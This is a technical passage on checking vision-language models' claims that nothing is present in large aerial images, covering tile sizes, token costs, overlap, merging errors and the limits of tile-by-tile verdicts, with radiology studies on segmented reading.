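A model can also miss targets that are large enough to see, because a single call gives it too much to search or report. GPT-5.6 missed targets this way when Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image. They also tried two and four tiles, and repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Tiles per call | GPT-5.6 recall | Claude Sonnet 5.5 recall |
|---|---|---|
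| 1 | 77% | 98% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% |
| 4 | 68% | 85% |
| 8 | 47% | 88% |

Long lists alone can't explain GPT-5.6's drop, because with eight tiles the median call had only four symbols to report. The Claude figures are harder to interpret because images with four or eight tiles exceeded Claude's limit. The service shrank them, and part of the loss comes from the lower *S*.

Some models do miss items when the list is long. On artificial images with symbols of constant size, raising the number of copies from 2 to 96 reduced Qwen3-VL's recall from 100% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57% of the 96 copies, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, found all of them. GPT-6.1 found nearly every copy in images with 324. Newer models have therefore largely overcome this problem when the symbols are well separated.

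In twelve images with 196 copies of the symbol each, Claude Opus 5.5 found every copy in ten and returned an empty list for the other two. This kind of failure matters much more to an overseer, because a program that treats an empty list as "absent" would have recorded no targets in those two images. The overseer also cannot rely on an error message. In the test with up to 96 copies, 335 of 336 calls ended normally, including those that missed most of their targets.

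An almost empty car park has few vehicles to report, so the greater risk comes from the amount of tarmac, paint and street furniture the model must search. Shi and colleagues tested this by enlarging the background while keeping 16 symbols at the same size and the same *S*. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 100% at one megapixel to 91% at 8.4 megapixels. In another test, they surrounded one block of a floor plan with eight more in the same call, and GPT-5.6's F1 score on the original block fell from 0.73 to 0.52. The extra blocks also lowered *S*, but F1 fell by a similar amount on the floor plans where *S* stayed above 1. When they cut the enlarged plans into tiles, the score on the original block hardly changed as blocks were added.

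Vohra and Xu, by contrast, saw accuracy rise when they sent up to nine tiles and an overview in a single call. Each of their questions asked about something specific, such as the colour of a particular object, so the model could ignore most of the tiles. When the task is to find any vehicle at all, the model must examine every tile.

With Claude and OpenAI models, sending one tile per call adds few tokens, because the number of visual tokens depends on the total area. Each call repeats only the instructions and any reference picture, which came to a few hundred tokens in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. If a tile is still too crowded, for example because there is a market in one corner of the car park, a program can split it into four smaller tiles at the same scale. Shi and colleagues calculate that the four tiles together use 4% to 9% more visual tokens than the original tile with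 GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini uses about the same number of tokens for any image, so four tiles use about four times as many, but each target also covers twice as many tokens across.

### The minimum cost of seeing an image

Target scale also determines the smallest number of visual tokens that a complete scan can use. At scaling factor *s*, one token covers *t*/*s* original pixels on each side. Since *S* = *m* · *s*/*t*, that width equals *m*/*S*, and the token covers an area of (*m*/*S*)². Dividing the image's area by the area of one token gives the number needed:

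minimum tokens = (image area / target area) · *S*²

The token size has cancelled out, so the minimum is the same for every service. In the car park, with *S* = 1.5, it is:

- 64-pixel vehicles: 48,000,000/4,096 × 2.25, or about 26,000 tokens
- 20-pixel vehicles: 48,000,000/400 × 2.25 = 270,000 tokens

Sending the 63 tiles to Claude at full size uses about 86,000 tokens. At that size, a vehicle must be 42 pixels wide to reach an *S* of 1.5, and a 20-pixel vehicle reaches only 0.71. Sixty-three verdicts of "absent" are therefore good evidence about the larger vehicles but weaker evidence about the smaller ones. An *S* of 0.71 would have been enough for Claude Opus 5.5 to find 90% of the line-drawn symbols, but nobody has shown that it is enough for grey cars.

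An overseer who insists on 1.5 for every vehicle must enlarge the tiles, and sometimes cut smaller ones. For Claude, a 1,024-pixel tile enlarged 2.1 times would need 77 × 77 = 5,929 tokens. That exceeds the limit of 4,784, and the service would shrink the tile again. The widest square that fits is 69 tokens across, or 920 original pixels. For Gemini, which gives a square image about 33 by 33 tokens whatever its size, enlarging a tile achieves nothing, and the tile must be no more than 440 pixels wide. With an overlap of 64 pixels throughout, the scans come out as follows:

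| Service | Enlargement | Tile width in original pixels | Tiles | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.1 times | 920 | 70 | 333,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.4 times | 1,024 | 63 | 374,000 |
| Gemini | none | 440 | 352 | 384,000 |

All three exceed the minimum of 270,000 because tiles overlap and don't fit the photograph exactly.

Since the formula squares *S*, a model that can recognise smaller targets needs much less compute for a scan. Between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4, the *S* needed for 90% recall and precision on the artificial images fell from 0.76 to 0.29, which reduces the minimum compute almost sevenfold. But better models can't reduce that minimum to zero. If no call shows some corner of the car park at a sufficient scale, the model will give the same answer whether or not a car is there, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. This also applies to agents that choose their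 own crops.

A claim that nothing is present can't be checked until someone states the size of the smallest target, because the formula depends on it. Halving that target's width quadruples the number of tokens needed. At an *S* of 1.5, 10-pixel targets need at least 1.1 million tokens and 5-pixel targets at least 4.3 million. If the claim is simply "there is nothing on the tarmac", the overseer can't work out the scale, the number of tiles or the number of tokens, and any scan could miss an object too small for it to detect.

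For vehicles, the minimum size can be worked out from facts about the flight. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a car 2 metres wide is 20 pixels wide, and the overseer can plan for that. A loose bolt 3 centimetres long would cover less than a third of a pixel. Nobody could confirm from this photograph that the tarmac is free of bolts, however many tiles it was divided into, so the right verdict on every tile would be "cannot tell".

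## Targets cut by tile borders

The containment premise, that every target lies whole inside some tile, fails in a grid without overlap whenever a border crosses a target.

Take a vehicle 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high, placed at random in the car park photograph. Its left edge can start at 7,937 positions. The 48-tile grid has seven vertical borders, and each cuts the vehicle at 63 of those positions, so a vertical border cuts it with probability 7 × 63/7,937 = 5.6%. The five horizontal borders do so with probability 5 × 63/5,937 = 5.3%. The chance that at least one border cuts the vehicle is therefore:

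1 − (1 − 0.056) × (1 − 0.053) = 0.106, or about 11%

For a 20-pixel vehicle it is 3.2%. A cut vehicle isn't always missed. If a judge can recognise a vehicle from three-quarters of its width, a single border can cause a miss only when both pieces are narrower than that, which is true of about half the cuts.

Smaller tiles make small targets easier to see, but they also have more borders, which cut more targets. Gemini needs 440-pixel tiles to show a 20-pixel vehicle at a sufficient scale (see the previous section). Without overlap, those tiles would cut 26% of the 64-pixel vehicles.

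Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on drawings. Splitting each image into a two-by-two grid of non-overlapping tiles cut 9% to 19% of the symbols, depending on the data set, and a four-by-four grid cut 29% to 49%. A two-by-two split of the car park photograph would cut only 1.8% of 64-pixel vehicles, because they are small compared with the photograph. The 19% came from floor plans 1,000 pixels wide. Randomly placed squares would have to be about 90 pixels wide to be cut at that rate in those plans.

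### Overlapping by one target

The 63-tile grid avoids these cuts because its overlap is as wide as the largest target. To see why that is always enough, suppose tiles are *t* pixels wide and neighbours share *v* pixels, so that a new tile starts every *t* − *v* pixels. A target of width *m*, no wider than *v*, has its left edge at *x*. Let *a* be the start of the last tile that begins at or before *x*. The next tile begins at *a* + *t* − *v*, which is to the right of *x*, so the target's right edge satisfies:

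*x* + *m* < *a* + *t* − *v* + *m* ≤ *a* + *t*

The tile that starts at *a* ends at *a* + *t*, so it holds the target's full width. If there is no next tile, this one reaches the edge of the photograph and the target must end inside it. By the same argument, one row holds the target's full height, so the tile in that column and row contains the whole target. For example, a van centred on the old border at 1,024 spans pixels 992 to 1,056. In the grid with a 64-pixel overlap, the second column runs from 960 to 1,984 and holds the van's full width.

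Going from 48 tiles to 63 adds about 21,000 visual tokens with Claude, mostly because of rounding up to whole rows and columns. Nine columns can overlap by up to 152 pixels and still span the photograph, and seven rows can overlap by up to 194. If a program spaces the 63 tiles evenly, instead of sliding the last column and row inwards, any target up to 152 pixels wide will therefore appear whole in at least one tile. The 48 tiles overlap by 27 pixels if they are evenly spaced, which is enough for a 20-pixel car, but they would still cut about 6% of 64-pixel vehicles.

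The price rises steeply as the target approaches the size of the tile:

| Largest target (pixels) | 1,024-pixel tiles needed |
|---|---|
| 27 | 48 |
| 152 | 63 |
| 256 | 88 |
| 512 | 165 |
| 900 | 2,436 |

A second scan with the grid shifted by half a tile in both directions is a poor substitute. It brings the total to 111 tiles, and both scans still cut some targets. For example, a van centred at (1,024, 512) lies on a vertical border of the first grid and a horizontal border of the second.

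The overlap should depend on the size of the target, but detection software often sets it as a percentage of the tile size. SAHI's guide suggests starting at 20% and raising it to 30% or 40% if the user notices missed detections at the boundaries. An overseer who can't see the photograph won't notice them. For 1,024-pixel tiles, 20% is about 205 pixels, which is more than the car park needs. But when Shi and colleagues used the same percentage with 512-pixel tiles on large floor plans, 15% of the symbols were not safely inside any tile.

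### Targets that do not fit the grid

An overseer may not know how large a target can be. For the car park photograph, adding one overview solves this. Every target up to 152 pixels wide fits whole in at least one of the 63 evenly spaced tiles. In the overview, which is the reduced copy of the photograph that Claude receives, a target 152 pixels wide has a target scale of 1.5, and wider targets have a larger scale. Together, the tiles and the overview show every target from 42 pixels upwards whole and at a scale of at least 1.5. The two ranges meet at 152 pixels by coincidence. For a larger photograph, the program might need an intermediate layer, such as 2,048-pixel tiles shown at half size.

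Some evidence supports combining scales in this way. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, tested object detectors on DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs several thousand pixels wide. Two detectors that received only the whole photograph at full size did worse than a combination of tiles and a reduced view, with the largest gap on objects more than 256 pixels across. Adding a reduced view to the full-size one closed the gap.

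For a long, thin target, the overseer should use the short side to judge visibility and the long side to set the overlap. A fallen barrier 400 pixels long and 20 pixels thick, lying horizontally, requires an overlap of 400 pixels between columns but far less between rows. If it could lie in any direction, both overlaps must be 400 pixels, which takes 117 tiles. A single figure for the target's size can mislead. Shi and colleagues use the square root of width times height, which gives 89 pixels for the barrier and a comfortable target scale of 3.2 in a full-size tile for Claude, even though the barrier is only 0.7 of a token thick.

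Overlapping tiles doesn't help when the target is larger than a tile. If a drone flew much lower and a lorry were 1,200 pixels long, every 1,024-pixel tile would cut it. The program can then use larger tiles shown at half size, because a lorry that large would still cover plenty of tokens. The overseer can also redefine the target as a part that fits. A cable may cross the whole car park, but "any 100-pixel stretch of cable" fits inside a tile. This works if a judge can recognise a cable from a stretch of that length.

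The edge of the photograph also cuts targets, and no neighbouring tile shows the rest, so a car with its bonnet inside the frame and its boot outside does not appear whole in any tile. The overseer can exclude such cars by limiting the claim to the ground at least 64 pixels inside the frame. Any vehicle up to 64 pixels across that touches this ground lies entirely within the photograph. The excluded strip is 3.7% of the picture. If that strip matters, the operator can fly the drone so that the frame extends past the car park, or take several photographs that overlap by at least one vehicle length.

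### The safe-splitting theorem

Even when every target lies whole in some tile, a model could still find fewer targets in the tiles than in the whole photograph. The theorem by Shi and colleagues mentioned in the previous section gives three conditions under which splitting is safe, meaning that this doesn't happen on average. They call each piece of the image a view:

- No view zooms out: every view shows its part of the image at least as large as the whole-image call does.
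- Neighbouring views overlap by one target.
- The model is monotone, which means that showing the same region with more tokens doesn't lower the expected number of targets found, and neither does removing surrounding content at the same scale.

The proof assigns each possible target position to one view that contains the whole target. It then compares the whole-image call with that view in two steps. Cropping the image to the view, without enlarging it, removes content, so by monotonicity the expected number of finds in the assigned region doesn't fall. Enlarging the crop to its final size adds tokens, so the number doesn't fall in this step either. Adding up the regions gives the result for the whole image. The comparison excludes targets cut by the edge of the image.

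The overlap condition is a simple way to meet an exact requirement. Wherever a whole target could lie in the image, some view that isn't zoomed out must contain all of it, with the target's centre at least half a target's width inside the area from which the program keeps reports.

If any condition is dropped, there is a model for which splitting fails:

- *Overlap.* Imagine a model that reports exactly the targets that lie whole in its picture. It finds the van at pixel 1,024 in the whole photograph but never in the 48 tiles.
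- *No zooming out.* A model may recognise targets at the scale of the whole-image call but at nothing smaller. If the tiles shrink the picture, it finds none.
- *More tokens do no harm.* A model that finds every target at the original scale, and none at any larger scale, loses all of them when a program enlarges the tiles.
- *Less content does no harm.* A model that answers only when it sees the complete image finds nothing in any tile.

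These models are artificial, but some real ones are similar. The OpenAI models that did worse with very large images did not meet the third condition on the list. The fourth condition can fail when a target is recognisable only from its surroundings.

Shi and colleagues tested monotonicity on twelve artificial images, each with 48 targets and 48 look-alikes. For each of eight models, they made five comparisons in which the theory predicts which call should find more targets. Of the 40 results, 24 were statistically significant in the predicted direction and none was significant in the opposite direction. In one comparison, overlapping tiles at the same scale as the whole image raised recall by 6 to 37 percentage points, and the increase was significant for four models.

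This support is weaker than it first appears. Eight of the 24 significant results came from comparing crops of the original with crops of a blurrier copy, a comparison the theorem doesn't rely on. Of the other 32 predictions, 16 were significant. None of the 16 was for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1, partly because those models had already found 76% and 91% of the targets in the whole images. With only twelve images, a model could lose several points from splitting without the test detecting it. Shi and colleagues calculate that if the true effects were at the worst end of the measured ranges, the guarantee would weaken by up to 15 percentage points for Qwen3-VL and not at all for three of the models.

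### What the splitting rule gains

The theorem leads to a rule for sending images. The caller uses a target scale of 1.5, or the scale of the whole-image call if that is higher. A program cuts the largest views the service accepts at that scale, overlaps them by the size of one target, and keeps every position the model reports. On 34 architectural drawings and 60 large floor plans, Shi and colleagues compared this rule with sending the whole image, reduced to at most 1,600 pixels on its long side. The table gives recall for both methods and the rule's input tokens as a multiple of the whole-image call's. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

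| Model | Recall, drawings | Tokens | Recall, floor plans | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97% → 100% | 8.6× | 63% → 61% | 4.4× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% → 92% | 5.2× | 51% → 56% | 3.1× |
| Gemini 3.8 | 62% → 90%* | 7.6× | 25% → 43%* | 6.8× |
| Gemini 4 | 85% → 98%* | 7.5× | 50% → 57% | 6.7× |
| Qwen3-VL | 37% → 56%* | 6.1× | 5% → 12%* | 3.5× |

The gains were largest where each target had the fewest tokens in the whole-image view. For GPT-6.1, 49 of the 60 floor plans fitted into a single view, so the rule split few of them.

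The caller can calculate in advance how many tokens a scan will need. Shi and colleagues also derive the minimum number of tokens for any split that protects every position, and their rule used 1.6 to 3.5 times that minimum. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 306,000 tokens for scanning the car park with Claude, using a target scale of 1.5 for the smallest cars and an overlap wide enough for the largest. Without the overlap, the minimum was 270,000. The 70-tile scan in the previous section uses 333,000, so a more efficient layout could save little.

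The guarantee is only comparative, which is an important limitation for a claim of absence. A model that answers "absent" to every picture is perfectly monotone, and the theorem holds for it because it finds no targets in either the whole photograph or the tiles. Gemini 4 improved on the floor plans but still missed 43% of the symbols. Shi and colleagues prove that the conditions are compatible with any gain, from none to finding every target that the whole-image call missed. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the tiles can do worse on a particular photograph. The theorem gives an overseer a reason to prefer tiles to the whole photograph, but the reliability of 63 "absent" verdicts from a safe split still depends on the model.

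### Slicing before vision-language models

Overlapping tiles were in use before people sent pictures to language models. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) introduced the method behind the SAHI software. In tests with three detectors on drone and satellite pictures, slicing the pictures raised average precision, a standard detection score, by up to 6.8%. Training the detectors on slices added another 14.5% for small objects, and overlapping the slices by 25% added 2.9% more. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of slices, but memory use stayed the same.

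Later variants mostly try to reduce that time. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (Moretti, Jin and Mario, 2026) describes a version that uses either 6 or 12 slices, depending on the size of the image, and runs 20% to 25% faster than the original. It would cut the car park image into 12 slices about 2,250 pixels wide, with an overlap of nearly 340 pixels, so every vehicle would appear whole in at least one slice. But if the program reduced each slice to 512 pixels, the size used in training, a 20-pixel car would be less than five pixels wide.

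*ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) criticises such methods for still spending computing time on background. It proposes running a lightweight detector first and skipping the regions where that detector finds little. This makes sense for listing vehicles quickly but is unsuitable for checking a claim of absence, because the skipped regions are where a small car could go unnoticed, and they would have no verdict of their own.

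Becker and colleagues question how much of the reported gain comes from slicing itself. Earlier studies usually compared slicing with a detector that received a heavily reduced image. On VisDrone, a set of drone photographs typically about 1,360 pixels wide, detectors trained on whole images at 2,048 pixels scored 1.8 to 3.1 points higher on held-out photographs than a 1,280-pixel pass combined with tiles. On the much larger DOTA photographs, tiles did better by 4.3 to 5.6 points when combined with a new merging method. The car park photograph is closer in size to those in DOTA.

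### How merging can delete a vehicle

Overlapping tiles produce duplicate detections, because a car in the shared strip can appear in two tiles. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards any other box that overlaps it too much. Which boxes it discards depends on how the program measures overlap. Intersection over union divides the shared area by the total area the two boxes cover, while intersection over smaller divides it by the area of the smaller box.

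Suppose one tile shows a whole van and its neighbour shows part of the same van. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the boxes around the part and the whole have an intersection over union of 0.41, below the common threshold of 0.5, so the program keeps both and counts two vans. Intersection over smaller gives a value near 1, because the partial box lies inside the whole one, so the program correctly discards the partial box. But with this measure it would also discard a small car whose box lay inside the box of a lorry parked at an angle.

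Suppression is often harmless when the question is whether there is any vehicle at all, because it always leaves at least one box. It does harm if the remaining box is wrong. For example, the claimant might mark a long shadow as a vehicle with confidence 0.8, and a real car at the end of the shadow with confidence 0.6. Suppression can keep the shadow and discard the car. If the checker then rules that the shadow is not a vehicle, the list is empty. A narrower claim, such as "there is no ambulance", is also at risk, because a program that ignores vehicle type can merge an ambulance into the van beside it.

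Such errors are more likely in crowded scenes, where Moretti and colleagues note that standard suppression can remove true detections. Greedy merging, the default in SAHI, combines overlapping boxes instead of choosing between them. Becker and colleagues found that it also merged separate neighbouring objects. An early setting of their own method lost 20 to 25 percentage points of recall on objects with a close neighbour of the same kind, but a finer setting recovered most of the loss.

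Combining confidence scores can also lose targets. According to SAHI's guide, greedy merging averages the scores of the boxes it combines. A car with a score of 0.6 in one tile and 0.3 as a fragment in the next would get 0.45, and a program that dropped everything below 0.5 would lose it. Becker and colleagues propose a method that assigns a zero to any view that covers a place but has no detection there, so a car with a score of 0.8 in a tile and no detection in the overview gets 0.4. They tuned their thresholds to account for this, and overall accuracy improved. But the overview of the car park is too coarse to show a 20-pixel car, so a missed detection there should not lower the score from a tile.

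To avoid duplicates, some programs discard any box that touches the edge of a tile, assuming that a neighbouring tile shows the whole object. If the overlap is only 32 pixels, a 64-pixel van centred in the strip touches an edge in both tiles, so the program discards both boxes. Even with a 64-pixel overlap, the program loses a van that fills the strip exactly, from pixel 960 to pixel 1,023, because the van touches an edge of each tile even though both show it whole. A few extra pixels of overlap prevent this, and the evenly spaced grid has plenty. The filter would also remove a car cut by the edge of the photograph, which no other tile shows. Telling the claimant to ignore partly visible vehicles has the same effects.

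Another filter gives each tile a core, with neighbouring cores meeting in the middle of the strip their tiles share, and keeps a report only if its centre falls inside the core of the tile that produced it. Suppose two cores meet at pixel 992 and a van is centred at 991. The claimant places the van at 994 from the left tile and at 989 from the right. Each position falls in the other tile's core, so the program discards both reports, although the claimant found the van twice and was at most three pixels off. The theorem's exact condition therefore requires a margin of half a target inside each core.

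The rule from Shi and colleagues avoids these losses by keeping every report unmerged. They accept the duplicates as extra false reports, and show that merging weakens the guarantee by the share of true finds it removes. For the car park, the program should record a tile as "present" whenever the claimant reported a vehicle in it, even a partly visible one, and pass that tile to the checker. It can merge the boxes afterwards if someone wants a vehicle count.

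## Findings that no single tile contains

The locality premise is that a judge who sees only one tile can tell whether it contains the target. When this is true, the claim that the target is absent is a *local claim*, one that a judge can settle by looking at small regions one at a time. "No vehicle is visible in this photograph" is local because a judge can recognize a car without seeing the rest of the photograph.

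The overseer can test whether a claim is local without seeing the photograph. The overseer imagines several photographs of the same car park, with the claim true of each, and makes a mosaic by taking each tile from any one of them and keeping it in its original position. If the claim is true of every possible mosaic, it is local. Photographs without vehicles always produce a mosaic without vehicles, so the usual claim that no vehicles are present passes.

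"No two vans have the same number on the roof" fails the test. Suppose one photograph shows van 17 in the north-east corner and another, otherwise identical, shows it in the south-west corner. The claim is true of both photographs, but a mosaic that takes its north-east tiles from the first and its south-west tiles from the second contains two vans numbered 17. A judge who was right to accept each tile in its original photograph must also accept it in the mosaic, because the tile looks exactly the same.

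*TileNet* (2026), which describes a system for inspecting flat roofs by drone, notes that the tiles together retain all the information in the original image. Evidence is lost later, when a judge replaces each tile with the word "absent".

### Correct verdicts and a false conclusion

The two vans show how a tile-by-tile scan can miss a relation between distant objects. Every tile verdict of "no duplicate number here" is correct, but the conclusion that there is no duplicate anywhere is false. Four other kinds of claim fail in similar ways.

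Some targets are recognisable only from their surroundings. *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Solid Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2025) gives the example of a car, which is waste when abandoned in a forest but not when parked in a car park. If the claim is "there is no abandoned car" and one tile shows a car on bare ground, the judge correctly reports that nothing in the tile suggests the car is abandoned. The trees that would change this verdict are in the neighbouring tiles, which contain no car.

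A faint pattern can extend over many tiles. A leaking pipe under the car park may slightly darken a strip of tarmac 5,000 pixels long. Dry tarmac also varies in colour, so each judge, looking at a single tile, correctly reports nothing unusual, even though a long line of slightly dark tiles would be suspicious. *Paired CycleGAN-based virtual staining for 3D X-ray histology of bone-implant systems* describes a similar problem with a model that makes X-ray scans look like stained tissue slides. Small patches of the model's output can look convincing on their own, while the whole slide shows inconsistencies such as visible borders between tiles.

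A difference between two sides can also be invisible in every tile. Suppose the two edges of the car park should have matching rows of lamp posts, but there are twelve posts on the left and eleven on the right. The claim "no lamp post is missing" is false, but the gap looks like any other stretch of kerb in its tile.

Finally, a claim can concern a total or a proportion. If the car park has a limit of 300 vehicles and each of the 63 tiles shows five vehicles that appear in no other tile, there are 315 vehicles and the car park is over its limit, although no single tile shows this.

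### Chest films in six sections

Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1980) tested a method much like tiling in *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients*. Staff and resident radiologists looked for lung nodules, small round spots that can be a sign of cancer, on chest films shown either whole or piece by piece in six sections. The nodules' edges ranged from sharp to fuzzy.

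Eye-tracking studies had shown that radiologists did not examine large parts of the lungs with central vision, even when they reported an adequate search. In about 30% of misses, the reader had never looked close to the nodule. Showing one section at a time should therefore have helped by making readers cover more of the film.

Viewing the images in sections did not change the number of nodules found, but it led to 37% more false positives, so overall performance was worse. Sharp-edged nodules were easier to find than fuzzy ones.

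Rib endings and blood vessels can look like nodules, and a reader may need to see other parts of the chest to tell them apart, even though a nodule's small size and recognisable shape seem to make it an ideal local target. One radiologist tended to look back and forth between two sections before deciding about a doubtful spot, and had similar false-positive rates in both conditions. This is only one reader, but the result fits the explanation.

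Extra false alarms mainly waste the time of an overseer checking a claim of absence, but they can also lead to misses. If the readers had become stricter to bring their false alarms back down, they would probably have rejected some real nodules too.

Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, then studied how readers use the rest of the film. They added artificial nodules to two normal chest films, making 24 films with one nodule each, and four radiologists rated each nodule's visibility. Three other readers saw a cross marking the place to judge, then saw the film for between 60 and 480 milliseconds, too briefly to look elsewhere and come back. Their accuracy on nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at about 84%. At the longest exposure they identified all the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible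 ones, although they were looking straight at them.

In the last experiment, four more radiologists searched ten films freely while a device tracked their eyes. Carmody and colleagues counted how often a reader looked at a nodule, moved to a distant part of the film and returned. Readers did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55% of those reported with moderate confidence and 83% of those reported with low confidence.

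Carmody and colleagues conclude that readers compare doubtful spots with normal anatomy, but the eye movements alone are weaker evidence for this than these percentages suggest. The 1.7% rate reported for similar movements on films without nodules looks low because it is a share of all eye movements, while the other percentages are shares of nodules. It represents 59 movements in 94 viewings, or about six for every ten viewings.

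Comparison also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Readers made the same back-and-forth movement for 86% of the nodules they looked at but failed to report. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a related error in mammography, where radiologists usually have two views of each breast. They often dismiss a finding that appears in only one view as normal tissue or harmless asymmetry, although 9% to 38% of breast cancers can appear in only one view.

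### What experts see at a glance

Some evidence is so widely spread that experts can detect it without being able to say where it is. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested 49 breast radiologists in four experiments. The radiologists saw each mammogram, or part of one, for half a second and rated how abnormal it looked.

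The researchers measured performance with *d*′ (d-prime), the distance between the average ratings of abnormal and normal images, in standard deviations. A reader who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. At a *d*′ of 1, a reader with no bias towards either answer is right about 69% of the time. With both breasts in view, the radiologists reached a *d*′ of 1.14. When asked to click on the abnormality, they chose the right region 21% of the time, not significantly better than the 18% expected from random clicks.

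The radiologists got part of their evidence from comparing the two breasts. When each pair combined breasts from two different women, *d*′ fell to 0.66. But they also did better than chance with a single breast, even when it was the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other.

The experiment most relevant to tiles used patches that each showed about an eighth of a breast. Eleven radiologists compared patches from healthy women with patches from women with cancer. For patches that did not contain the tumour, *d*′ was only 0.33 to 0.40. Evans and colleagues calculate that eight such patches, if independent, would together give a *d*′ between 0.9 and 1.2, about as high as for a whole breast.

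Separate verdicts would discard much of this evidence. Suppose a reader calls a patch abnormal only if it looks worse than 95% of normal patches. With a *d*′ of 0.40 and independent patches, the reader would call at least one of the eight abnormal in 59% of women with cancer and 34% of healthy women. An overseer who added up the reader's ratings instead could flag 76% of the women with cancer at the same false alarm rate.

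An image can contain evidence of cancer before any target is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists a set of mammograms that included earlier images of women who later developed cancer. Some of these images had no visible sign of it, but radiologists still recognised abnormality at better than chance. The claimant could not have pointed to any tile in such an image as the location of the finding.

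But first impressions are much less accurate than a full examination. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, cite earlier experiments in which *d*′ was about 1 after a glimpse of a mammogram and 1.9 after free viewing, and 1.0 and 2.5 for chest films. In their own experiment, they let one group of radiologists take as long as they liked to form a first impression, without searching for a tumour. These radiologists took about 5.5 seconds per image and did not do consistently better than a group who had half a second. Untrained observers did no better than chance in either condition.

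First impressions also vary between experts. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* asked 39 radiologists to rate the same mammograms on two occasions. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 13 met the minimum standard of 0.6 for agreement with their own earlier ratings.

A first impression is more useful to an overseer when it points to a particular place in the image. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* distinguishes an impression that guides the eye to a suspicious place from one that comes from the image as a whole. With the first kind, the claimant can name a tile for the checker to examine. A whole-image impression, such as "Something about this photograph looks wrong", doesn't tell the checker where to look.

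### Smaller tiles and lost context

Image-recognition models can also do worse when tiles become too small. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) tested three models on photographs of insects from traps, cut into tiles of various sizes that were each enlarged to 1,024 pixels. All three did best with tiles 512 pixels wide and worst with the two smallest sizes, about 170 and 128 pixels. Small insects may be hard to distinguish from debris without their surroundings. But smaller tiles also cut more insects in two, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing context.

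The best tile size depends on the task. For recognising growth patterns in lung tumours, *CellOMaps* (2025) tested tiles from 224 to 1,024 pixels wide and found that 448 worked best. A tile had to contain enough tissue to identify a pattern, but not so much that it covered two patterns. In *Enhancing head and neck cancer detection accuracy in digitized whole-slide histology*, 224-pixel tiles did better than both smaller tiles and 512-pixel tiles.

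*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) reports that language models reading tissue slides were generally more accurate when shown a larger total area of tissue. Patch size, magnification and the number of patches also affected accuracy.

Small tiles can work well when the target is local. In *Tracking Moose Using Aerial Object Detection*, Indris, Rahman and colleagues (2025) cut aerial photographs of moose in snow into patches of three sizes. Some photographs were 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, and the smallest patches were about 500 by 333 pixels before any overlap. Three detectors each reached an average precision of at least 93% in at least one configuration. The detectors could learn to recognise a moose when only 30% of it was in the patch.

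An overseer can learn little about false alarms from this result, because the researchers left out every patch that contained no moose. Most tiles in a real scan are empty, and the chest films suggest that judging a small region alone may cause errors on such tiles. Indris and colleagues warn that very small patches can produce more false positives from background blobs.

### Why more overlap is not enough

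Overlap between tiles keeps targets whole. In *SelvaBox* (2025), a collection of aerial images of tropical trees, 40-by-40-metre tiles with 75% overlap show more than 99.9% of the tree crowns whole. One might object that enough overlap would therefore solve the problem, since every target would appear in some tile with plenty of space around it.

Overlap can also guarantee some context. Suppose a target is *m* pixels wide and a judge needs to see *c* pixels on each side of it. The target and its surroundings form a region *m* + 2*c* pixels wide, and the overlap must be at least that large. For the car park's largest vehicles and 1,024-pixel tiles, the numbers are:

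| Surroundings needed on each side | Overlap needed | Tiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 pixels | 63 |
| 128 pixels | 320 | 99 |
| 256 pixels | 576 | 221 |
| 400 pixels | 864 | 1,485 |
| 480 pixels | 1,024 | Impossible |

No amount of overlap can guarantee 480 pixels of surroundings on every side of the vehicle, because the vehicle and those surroundings would fill the whole tile. A tile that contains the vehicle cannot also contain a sign 1,500 pixels away that reserves a bay for ambulances.

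Overlapping the tiles doesn't help with relations between distant objects either. Even if a judge examined all of the almost 35 million possible placements of a 1,024-pixel tile on the photograph, two vans 5,000 pixels apart would never appear in the same tile. More overlap also makes totals harder to get right, because it produces more duplicates.

### Wider views

Larger tiles can provide nearby context with fewer visual tokens. A set of 48 tiles, each 1,536 pixels wide and overlapping its neighbors by 576 pixels, guarantees 256 pixels of surroundings around every vehicle, except where the photograph ends. Claude models accept these tiles at full size, so the target scale stays the same. The scan uses about 145,000 visual tokens, compared with about 303,000 for the 221 smaller tiles. However, the judge has more to search in each tile, which can lower recall.

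*Remote SAMsing* (2026) shows one benefit of such a margin. Its software outlines objects in aerial images. Without a margin, the outlines stopped short of the tile edges, so the software could not join the pieces of an object. Adding a margin made the outlines continue across the edges.

Each verdict remains easy to check because the checker can look at the same enlarged tile as the claimant. The overseer still has to assume that nothing beyond the margin matters. A margin of 256 pixels, or about 26 metres, is probably more than enough for finding an ordinary vehicle, but it may not be enough for deciding whether a car is abandoned.

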